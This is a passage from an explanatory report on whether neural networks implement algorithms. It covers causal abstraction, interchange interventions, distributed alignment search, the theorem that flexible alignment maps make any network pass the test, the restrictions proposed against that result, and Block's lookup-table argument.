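An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the base, but sets part of the hidden state to the values it has when the network runs on the source. Here the base is (1, 0, 0, 1), the source is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the experimenter replaces the values of the two units for the first pair.

| | Comparison units | Network's output | s1, s2 | Algorithm's answer |
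|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.98: yes | 0, 0 | yes |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0: yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| Base with the source's first pair | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01: no | 1, 0 | no |

Each input on its own gets a yes, but combining their hidden states produces a no, as the algorithm predicts. (These outputs depend on two output weights being −0.99. The preprint by Geiger, Harding and Icard prints them as +0.99, which would give 1.98 for the base, and so a wrong answer. The formula for a similar network in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms.)

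The translation can't cover every state an experimenter could create. No input makes both units for a pair positive, but someone could set both of the first pair's units to 2. The mapping would translate these equal values as "same". If the second pair is also the same, the algorithm outputs yes, but the network computes 4 − 3.96 = 0.04 and outputs no. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave a group's activations untranslated unless some input produces them. Interchange interventions stay within this limit because they copy each group's values from real runs.

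For a small network, researchers can check every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger hand-wired network that handles three shapes, and so has 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each comparison. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm match in every case.

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm this exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Suppose someone wrongly assumes that the x1 − x2 unit alone carries s1 in the small hand-wired network, and swaps only that unit. With the base 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source 0, 1, 0, 0, the unit is zero on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs yes. The algorithm predicts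 no, because the two values in the source's first pair differ. Across all 256 combinations of base and source, the network's output matches the prediction 176 times, or 69 per cent. Swapping both units raises this to 100 per cent.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all the variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. However, the score covers only the interventions that the translation allows and compares only the final outputs. If the base and source are always the same input, the score is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

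A network that scores 99 per cent doesn't strictly implement the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that it may perfectly implement a variant that includes the network's mistakes, which is again the problem of miscomputation. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain the network better, for example if a larger system treats the odd outputs as errors and corrects them. Choosing the simpler algorithm for this reason requires more than the matching condition, which the variant satisfies better.

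### Describing the hidden state differently

Grouping units works only if each unit belongs to a single variable. In trained networks, one unit often helps carry several values at once, as connectionists found in the 1980s. Researchers can sometimes separate the values by describing the hidden state differently before grouping units.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a small model that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If the inputs x1 and x2 are plotted as a point on a graph, the model's two intermediate units give that point's coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The input 0, 1 gives activations of 0.34 and 0.94, while 1, 1 gives 1.28 and 0.60. Both activations change when x1 changes, so neither unit holds x1.

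Suppose an experimenter wants to run the model on the input 0, 1 but with the value of x1 from the input 1, 1. The output should be 1. Copying only the first unit's activation gives 1.28 and 0.94, a combination that no input produces, and the model outputs 0. The experimenter can instead rotate both sets of activations back by 20 degrees, which recovers 0, 1 and 1, 1. Copying the first number of the second pair into the first pair and rotating forward again gives 1.28 and 0.60, and the model outputs 1.

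The rotation loses no information, because the experimenter can always undo it. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any reversible re-description of this kind a translation. If an algorithm matches groups of variables in the re-described network, they call it an abstraction-under-translation. (This report calls the re-description of a hidden state an alignment map.)

### Learning the rotation

The experimenter in this example knew the angle. In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Even without rotations, the search for an alignment can be large. Assigning each of 16 units to s1, s2 or neither allows about 43 million groupings, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe how earlier methods had to search through such possibilities by brute force. They replaced this with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment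 that trains networks:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both hidden states.
3. Copy the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own weights alone.
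5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

Some coordinates can be left out of every variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a remaining set of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Researchers originally searched by hand for the number of coordinates each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this search with a mask of values between 0 and 1, learned together with the rotation, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model.

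*Distributed Alignment Search*, a teaching page from Bau Lab, explains that the method assumes each variable occupies a linear subspace of the hidden state, meaning a set of directions in it. The directions in a rotation are at right angles, so two units can hold at most two separate variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) considers three concepts stored as three directions in a two-dimensional space. These can't all be at right angles, so an experimenter can't set each one independently. A rotation could therefore miss values that a network stores in overlapping directions or in some non-linear form.

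### What the search found in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the network they had trained on the same-or-different task. They couldn't tell from its weights whether it compared adjacent pairs, and they couldn't find groups of units that matched the two comparisons. But after applying a learned rotation, they found a perfect alignment. This result is the basis for their claim, quoted earlier, that the network "truly implements" the algorithm.

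A perfect alignment doesn't by itself show that the network has already compared anything at the layer in question. If we treat the memory of the device with a lookup table as one undivided state, it has no parts to match the two comparisons. But if the device keeps each object in its own cell, we can group cells 1 and 2 as s1 and cells 3 and 4 as s2, and read each group as "same" when its two cells have equal contents. When we replace cells 1 and 2 with values from another input, the device looks up the new list and gives the answer that the adjacent-pairs algorithm predicts. It passes every such test, although it only copies the objects and looks up the answer in a table. It also passes for the alternate-pairs algorithm if we instead group cells 1 and 3, and cells 2 and 4.

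Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore examined the parts they had found. In a second experiment, on language, they aligned part of a network with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". They could split this part into smaller parts that represented the words' identities, much like the device's memory cells. They couldn't split the equality variables in the same-or-different network this way. That suggests the network had already reduced each pair of objects to a comparison by that layer, which is better evidence for the adjacent-pairs algorithm than the perfect alignment alone. It isn't conclusive, because the network could still represent the objects' identities in a form that a linear search doesn't find.

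### A comparison that no part makes

Rotations are a modest kind of re-description. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second circuit to show what more complicated ones can do. It has the same four inputs, each 0 or 1, and two intermediate variables:

- D1 is 1 if x1 = x2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is the correct answer to the whole task, calculated directly from all four inputs.

The output copies D2. No part of the circuit holds the result of comparing x3 with x4, and D1 has no effect on the output.

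We can recover the missing comparison from D1 and D2 together. The answer is yes exactly when the two comparisons agree, so the answer and the first comparison determine the second. The two items in the second pair are the same when D1 = D2 and different otherwise. Replacing D2 with the second comparison re-describes the circuit as the adjacent-pairs algorithm, and the re-description is reversible because we can work out D2 again from the two comparisons.

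It also passes the interchange test. The table repeats the earlier swap, with the base 1, 0, 0, 1 and the source 0, 0, 1, 1.

| | D1, D2 in the circuit | s1, s2 after re-description | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Source | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| Base with the source's s1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |

The last row shows why many people would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm. To change s1 while leaving s2 alone, the experimenter has to translate the new pair of comparisons back into values for D1 and D2, which means working out that "same" and "different" disagree and writing the resulting no into D2. The circuit then copies the no to its output. In the hand-wired network, the experimenter changes only the first pair's units, and the later layers compute the no.

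The difference is even clearer if we want to fix the first comparison at "same" for every input. In the hand-wired network, we can do this by setting two units to zero. In the second circuit, we have to set D1 to 1 and also give D2 a new rule that compares x3 with x4 and ignores the other inputs, so we would be adding the missing comparison to the circuit ourselves.

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow such changes of rule as long as they behave like ordinary interventions. Interventions on different variables must have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on a variable must override the first. These requirements ensure that an experimenter can control the algorithm's variables separately, but not that the original system has separate parts for those variables. The second circuit has no such parts and still meets the requirements.

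### Implementation relative to a class of re-descriptions

Geiger, Harding and Icard first require, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of some re-description of the system. Their full definition specifies a class of permitted re-descriptions. A system implements an algorithm relative to that class if and only if at least one re-description in the class makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system.

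Whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of re-descriptions we permit. If we permit only grouping, the hand-wired network implements the adjacent-pairs algorithm, but the trained network apparently doesn't. If we also permit rotations, the trained network does. The second circuit counts only if we permit a wider class, because its re-description turns 0, 0 into 0, 1, and a rotation leaves 0, 0 unchanged. If we permit every reversible re-description, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it.

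Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to accept the definition without limiting the class. In their view, a causal explanation tells us what would happen if we changed something, and an alignment that passes the test does this for every variable in the algorithm. They attribute the reluctance to count the second circuit to a judgement about what makes a good explanation. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and we want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

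For example, suppose a child succeeds at the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the adjacent-pairs algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell whether two arrows point the same way. We couldn't make that prediction if she worked like the second circuit, which has no separate comparison that could take arrows as input.

This reply keeps the definition simple but leaves out much of what people usually mean by implementation. The hand-wired network and the second circuit both implement the algorithm in the broad sense, but only the hand-wired network has a part whose state we could read to learn whether the second pair matches. Anyone looking for a reasoner in a network wants to find such parts, so with the broad definition they must rely on the theory of explanation to answer their main question.

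### Chalmers's account and causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard present their definition as a more precise version of Chalmers's causal account. In both accounts, implementation requires matching causal structure, and a record of actual states isn't enough, but the accounts differ on several details.

| | Chalmers | Geiger, Harding and Icard |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | An automaton whose state is a list of components | Any computational model with variables and rules, including such automata |
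| A part of the system | A separate physical region | A group of variables, possibly after a re-description |
| What must match | The next value of each component, for every combination of values and inputs | The result of every intervention that has a translation |
| Protection against bad mappings | Separate regions, and perhaps a uniform mechanism | The limit, if any, on permitted re-descriptions |

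Allowing re-descriptions answers Sprevak's objection that separate locations aren't necessary, because two variables can share the same units if a rotation separates them. But Chalmers had relied on separate regions to make false mappings hard to find. Separate regions left only 40 choices for an automaton with twenty components, whereas a rotation of a hidden state with 4,096 units has more than eight million adjustable angles. The same rotation must work for every input, which still rules out many mappings, but separate regions no longer restrict them further.

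Brown's objection that Chalmers's automata can perform any computation in one step also applies to causal models. A model that maps inputs directly to answers is an abstraction of every network that answers correctly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues classify comparing a network with such a model as a test of behaviour. Causal abstraction therefore tests a claim about how a network reaches its answers only if the proposed algorithm includes the intermediate steps.

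Chalmers's requirement is stricter about how the steps connect, because he asks for a match at every transition. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose a mechanism-level version of causal abstraction that restores some of this strictness. Ordinary constructive abstraction requires only that interventions have matching results. Their version also requires each rule in the algorithm to correspond to a particular arrangement of the network's rules. In the hand-wired network, for instance, the rule for s1 would correspond to the connections from x1 and x2 to the first pair's units. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet the stronger condition.

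## The proof that any network can pass the test, and the proposed restrictions

Causal abstraction tests a claim about a network only if something limits the alignment maps that researchers may use. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for the task a network solves is an abstraction of that network if the alignment map can be any reversible re-description of its hidden states. The network and the algorithm then agree after every interchange intervention, even one that copies a value from a run that already contained an intervention.

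The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it doesn't imply that a network trained on the same-or-different task implements a chess program. But many algorithms can give the same outputs. If the objects are always 0 or 1, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions passes the test for the adjacent-pairs algorithm, the alternate-pairs algorithm, and any other algorithm that gives the right answers and fits inside the network.

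### The five assumptions

1. Someone could write all the possible inputs in a numbered list, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same hidden state.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that clearly produces it.
4. The network is large enough. It has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
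5. The network gives the right output for every input.

Text and digital images meet the condition on inputs, because both consist of a finite number of symbols or pixel values. The condition on outputs can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every word its top choice, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The requirement that different inputs produce different hidden states is harder to meet. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights meets it with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Simpler networks may not meet it, because replacing negative results with zero can destroy information. The comparison units in the hand-wired network are all zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to that network. Training rarely makes two inputs produce exactly the same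 hidden state. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network trained on the same task and found no such pair. They also found none in nine repetitions with other random seeds.

### Sending each swap to an unused state

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose one layer of a network has three units and gives each of the 16 four-bit inputs a different hidden state. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numerals, so 0, 0, 1, 1 is input 3. We then re-describe each hidden state as its input's number repeated three times, so the state for input 3 becomes 3, 3, 3. One coordinate will stand for the algorithm's first comparison, another will stand for its second, and the third is a spare that records which input the network is running on.

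Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read any comparison from it. A 3 in the first coordinate means "same" for the adjacent-pairs algorithm, because the first two objects of input 3 match, and "different" for the alternate-pairs algorithm, because the first and third objects don't.

The table shows what happens when an experimenter copies the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 0.

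| | New description | Adjacent pairs | Alternate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | same, same: yes | same, same: yes |
| Source 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | same, same: yes | different, different: yes |
| Base with the source's first coordinate | 3, 0, 0 | same, same: yes | different, same: no |

No input produces the description 3, 0, 0, so we can choose which hidden state it refers to. We choose an unused hidden state from which the network outputs yes if we want it to match the adjacent-pairs algorithm, or no if we want it to match the alternate-pairs algorithm. Only 16 of the 4,096 possible descriptions belong to real inputs, so we make this choice for the other 4,080, using a different hidden state each time.

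We won't run out of hidden states, because if the network clearly answers yes from one hidden state, it also answers yes from the infinitely many states close enough to it. The map remains reversible because no two descriptions share a hidden state. The full proof repeats this procedure layer by layer, using the spare units to carry forward information about earlier steps. It assumes that the inputs can be put in a numbered list, which means the swaps can be too. The hidden states that give a particular answer are too numerous for any such list, so some always remain unused.

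In this example, the person who constructs the map works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and puts the network in a state that gives that answer. The network doesn't compare anything after the swap.

### What the theorem shares with Putnam's argument

Sutter and colleagues, like Putnam, construct a mapping one state at a time, after looking up what the computation requires. Putnam assumed that a rock is never in the same state twice, and Sutter and colleagues assume that two different inputs never share a hidden state. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss the philosophical debate, but Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

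The closest precedent is Chalmers's proof that any object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. In a neural network, a hidden state that identifies the input serves as the input memory, and the unused hidden states provide the extra possibilities that Chalmers got from the dial.

The counterfactual condition doesn't block the theorem, because the required counterfactuals are true. If someone put the network into the hidden state we labelled 3, 0, 0, it would give the answer the algorithm predicts. The condition requires the network to behave correctly in every situation the mapping describes, but it doesn't limit how we choose the physical state that counts as "first comparison different". Chalmers's requirement that components occupy separate regions would exclude the map, because each new coordinate depends on all three units. He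 imposed this requirement to stop components from drawing on the state of the whole object, and an unrestricted alignment map allows them to do that.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also compare the theorem with a group of results that researchers usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. These results infer an internal structure from successful behaviour and, like the theorem, don't restrict the mapping between that structure and the physical states. This is a reason to be careful with any proof that a capable agent must contain a world model, because the model might exist only under a very contrived mapping.

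### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a computer could learn one. They used distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the units as they were and searched for the best groups. The next was a rotation, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

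The first task was the same-or-different task, with each object given as four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 units and answered almost perfectly after training. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy for the adjacent-pairs algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An experimenter using only rotations might conclude that the comparisons are easy to find early in the network and that later layers have combined them. With the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

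They then applied the same method to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible maps still scored over 80 per cent. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. A story introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If Ana and Ben are in a shop and Ben gives away a book, the answer is Ana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. Guessing between the two names would be right about half the time.

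Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. But Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all four models, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. It was less accurate for the two small models after full training, possibly because their hidden states had become so similar that the necessary information was hard to extract with the maps.

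These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. An alignment map can't improve a network's ordinary answers, because reversing the map without a swap restores the original hidden state. The untrained models therefore still couldn't identify who received the book. After a swap, however, the map determines which hidden state the network continues from, so a sufficiently flexible map can be trained to produce one that leads to the right name. Because the map can produce a perfect score in this way, the score is very little evidence of the model's own abilities.

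The flexibility needed to align the network with the algorithm seems to reflect what the model has learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers gave near-perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. Networks with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

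### An algorithm that the search couldn't find

All three kinds of map failed for one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and then computes the answer in a single step from this copy and the other three objects. In the trained same-or-different network, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent even with the flexible maps, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues varied the number of training examples. With the usual 1,280,000, the flexible map didn't exceed 55 per cent accuracy even on the training examples themselves. With only 1,000, it reached over 99 per cent on them. The map was apparently large enough to memorise a short list of swaps but too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

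The distances between hidden states suggest why the function was so complicated. In the third layer, the closest pairs of hidden states with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs with different results were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. In the inputs themselves, the closest pairs with different results were only about twice as far apart as the closest pairs with the same results. The network had kept information about the individual objects, but in differences so small that a map would have to magnify them.

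Reversible networks learned maps for every algorithm except the one that stores the first object, even with untrained models. Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps that the theorem requires is therefore true only of that one algorithm. The difficulty of learning a map gives some protection against false alignments, but how much depends on the algorithm and on how large a map the researchers try. A failed search is also weak evidence that an algorithm is absent, since a larger map or more training might have succeeded.

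### Permitting only linear maps

Most researchers already use only linear maps. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses the standard, rotation-based version of distributed alignment search. The proof fails for linear maps because a rotation applies one fixed rule to all hidden states, so researchers can't use it to send each swap to a hand-picked state.

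Geiger, Harding and Icard mention another reason to prefer linear maps. Later layers can easily extract a variable that lies along certain directions in the hidden state, because they begin by multiplying the hidden state by weights and adding up the products. The next layer is less likely to use a variable that only a deep network could extract.

But some networks store variables in ways that a linear map can't separate. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat the symbols they had seen. Some of these networks used "onion" codes, in which a vector's direction identifies a symbol and the vector's order of magnitude gives the symbol's position in the sequence.

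Suppose the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives 1.01 in the direction for A and 0.1 in the direction for B, while A, A, B gives 1.1 and 0.01. The second symbol is the one whose direction has a 1 in the first decimal place. No fixed direction holds the second symbol, so an experimenter limited to rotations could wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for it.

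It isn't clear how common such non-linear codes are in large models. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate a circle by giving it two coordinates, so linear maps can handle at least some curved arrangements. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model held a causal variable in a non-linear form. This may be partly because most searches can find only linear variables.

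Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps assume part of what they want to find out, which is how the network stores information, but if they permit every map, any network can pass the test. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards the linear assumption because rotations followed the Pythia model's progress so closely, but they couldn't turn this intuition into an argument. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of a task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports false alignments from linear maps in trained language models, as a later section describes.

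### Permitting only the network's own parts

A stricter rule would let researchers group units but not re-describe them. This would restore much of what Chalmers wanted from separate regions. It would also exclude the same-or-different network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied, because they found its two comparisons only after a rotation. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps that kept the original units generally did worst.

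Whether this objection is serious depends on whether single units, or neurons, are natural parts of a network. Anthropic (2023) argued that they aren't, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. On this view, forbidding re-description would force researchers to divide a network into parts that aren't its natural ones.

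Constructive abstraction requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, but variables might share neurons even if every neuron had a single clear function. For example, a neuron that detects triangles in any position could contribute to both comparisons in the same-or-different task.

A middle course is to divide the network's variables into blocks, each corresponding to one variable of the algorithm, and permit any re-description within a block but none that mixes blocks. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that this boundary is exact. Every abstraction built on the blocks survives if a re-description only rearranges the contents of each block, and perhaps moves the coordinates to new positions, while any other re-description destroys at least one abstraction.

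Their main example has two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. A new variable y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are equal, replaces x1, while x2 stays the same under the name y2. The change is reversible, and interventions still have matching effects. But to set x1 to 0 in the new description, an experimenter has to copy y2 into y1. Reading x1 also requires both y1 and y2, so no single variable in the new description represents x1.

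The circuit that never compares its second pair passed the interchange test through the same kind of mixing, because its re-description replaced D2 with whether D1 and D2 agree. The rule by Zaghw and colleagues excludes that re-description if D1 and D2 count as separate blocks.

The guarantee applies to abstractions in general, so a re-description that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose an algorithm uses only whether x1 and x2 differ, and someone flips both whenever x3 is 1. This mixes x3 into another block, but x1 and x2 still differ exactly when they did before. The larger difficulty is that Zaghw and colleagues assume the blocks are already known. Someone has to justify dividing a trained network into particular blocks before this rule can exclude anything.

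### Making complicated maps count for less

Researchers could treat an alignment as weaker evidence the more complicated its map is, rather than forbid some maps. Philosophers have proposed similar simplicity criteria for physical computation. This approach would count against the map in the proof, which needs a separate decision for every combination of inputs, but would count little against a short rule for reading an onion code.

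Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. They point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a large probe may memorise answers instead of revealing what a network has encoded. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise by training it on arbitrary labels. Others reported accuracy at several levels of complexity, or penalised probes with longer descriptions. None of these methods became the accepted solution.

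Researchers can still compare results without an exchange rate. If one kind of map aligns an algorithm with a trained network but not with an untrained copy, the map alone can't explain the difference. By this standard, the rotations for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model provide some evidence about the model, and the eight-layer reversible maps provide none. The comparison doesn't show that the algorithm is right, because training could make several algorithms easier to align.

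Another possibility is to limit how much a map can magnify differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two causal models can have more than one alignment map between them. It defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't increase a vector's length. Such a limit would discourage experimenters from relying on differences as small as 0.0003, which a network might keep without using. But a network could amplify a small difference in its next layer, so a small difference isn't necessarily unused.

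### Testing a map on new names

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting the known cases so closely that nothing carries over to new ones. It handles every possible input because its author has already considered them all. A map learned from a sample has to handle cases outside the sample, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that this ability should be central to the test.

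Their main experiments with Pythia tested the maps on new sentences, and the maps passed, but the training and test sentences used the same names. When they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names in the test sentences, even the complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map remained perfect and the rotation still did reasonably well.

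This is the clearest separation between real and spurious alignment in their results. The trained model has learned to handle names in general, so a map that finds its variable should also work for unfamiliar names. The untrained model has not learned this, and its map seems to have learned what to do with each name individually.

The experiment also shows that "new inputs" is too vague a requirement, because new sentences with old names didn't expose the false alignment. Success with new names doesn't prove that the model does all the computation either. With enough examples, a very powerful map might learn the general rule for finding the recipient and apply it to any name, regardless of what the model had learned.

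### Two inputs that are always equal

A false explanation can pass the test even when the map is as simple as possible. Suppose a small network has two inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal in the data. One unit copies x1 and another copies x2. The output copies the unit that holds x1, and the other unit is unused.

Now suppose an algorithm copies its input to an intermediate value, then copies that value to its output. We can pair its input with x2, its intermediate value with the unit that holds x1, and its output with the network's output. The network and the algorithm then agree on the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. They also agree under intervention. For example, if the input is 0, 0 and an experimenter sets the intermediate value and its paired unit to 1, the network and the algorithm both output 1.

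The algorithm therefore passes as an abstraction of the network, although it wrongly identifies x2 as the source of the output. The mistake shows only when the inputs differ. For example, when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the network outputs 1, but the algorithm reads x2 and predicts 0.

Limiting the complexity of maps would not help, because each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a single unit or input. If we added the condition that the explanation applies only when x1 and x2 are equal, its predictions would be correct, but it would still name the wrong input as the cause. Some explanations hold only for a narrow range of inputs, and stating that range is good practice, but it doesn't correct a description of the mechanism that is wrong within the range.

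Testing more inputs would expose this error, but for any finite set of test inputs, someone could build a network that follows an algorithm on all of them and departs from it on another input. To rule this out, researchers need assumptions about which kinds of networks are likely to result from training.

### Matching the connections as well as the results

The mechanism-level version of causal abstraction that Lorenz and Tull propose deals with the equal inputs directly. It requires each rule in the algorithm to correspond to an arrangement of rules in the network. The algorithm's intermediate value copies its input, so there would have to be a connection from x2 to the unit that holds x1. No such connection exists, and a researcher could discover this without ever running the network on 1, 0. (Lorenz and Tull note that the definition by Englberger and Dhami, once corrected, amounts to this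 stricter condition.)

The map in the proof also seems to violate the requirement. The adjacent-pairs algorithm computes its first comparison from x1 and x2 alone, but the proof's coordinate for that comparison identifies the whole input, so it also depends on x3 and x4.

But it matters whether we check the connections before or after re-describing the network. If we replace D2 in the circuit discussed earlier with the missing comparison, we get the adjacent-pairs algorithm, with the same variables and rules, so every connection matches. To exclude that circuit, we would have to check its original connections or first limit which re-descriptions are allowed. Requiring connections to match is therefore a useful addition to a restriction on maps, but can't replace one.

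### Prediction as the mark of a good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion without narrowing their definition of implementation. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for interventions that control the network in the algorithm's terms. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good explanation, which in their view should help us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't observed.

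This standard favours maps that identify internal values the network normally uses to compare shapes, because we can reasonably expect the network to use those values for arrows too. A map built from a list of shapes gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows if the value exists only under that map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite some evidence that finding variables helps with prediction. Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and one altered version gave the price in Turkish lira. The models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used.

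Their answer also explains why no single restriction on maps is generally accepted. The best maps for prediction may differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks. To know how a network will change with further training, we also need to understand how it learns, and we can't get that from an alignment with the finished network.

The weakness of this answer is that it makes an explanation's success depend on which new cases we care about. If x1 and x2 will always be equal, the explanation that names x2 predicts the output as well as the correct one. We can tell the two explanations apart by setting x1 and x2 to different values, or by following the connections. Someone who asks which input the network uses wants the answer these checks give, even if no future prediction ever depends on it.

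## Evidence from behaviour and from reading internal states

A network's answers are the easiest evidence to collect, and they don't require an alignment map. But even perfect answers can't show that a system reasons. Block's classic argument for this, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses the giant lookup table mentioned earlier.

### A table of conversations

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. Each time someone types a remark, it finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types the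 next sentence. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything and so satisfies the definition.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which stores every sensible hour-long conversation. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, but they would still need 10^750 branches to cover everything the other person might say in 50 turns.

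Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. His argument covers potential as well as actual behaviour, since the machine would also have replied sensibly to remarks that nobody made. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is right, it doesn't help determine which algorithm a machine runs.

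Real networks are too small to be tables of this kind. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few to store 10^750 branches. The same reasoning applies to small tasks. A table for the same-or-different task with 100 shapes needs 100 million bits, even at one bit per answer. A network with a thousand 16-bit weights has only 16,000 bits, so if it answers every input correctly, it must exploit some regularity in the task.

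Someone could therefore add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in size. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. It also doesn't determine which compact procedure the system uses. He describes a second machine that calculates the paths of all the particles in a person's body and moves a robot accordingly. It doesn't need more storage for a longer conversation, but Block thinks that it arguably isn't intelligent either. (Someone who accepts causal abstraction might disagree, because the person's reasoning could be a coarser description of the same calculation.)

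Networks now produce answers that no one could have stored for them. For example, language models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. This rules out looking up the proofs, but it doesn't show which algorithm found them.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Two theorems draw a more specific conclusion from good behaviour. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can still make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The second theorem has three main premises:

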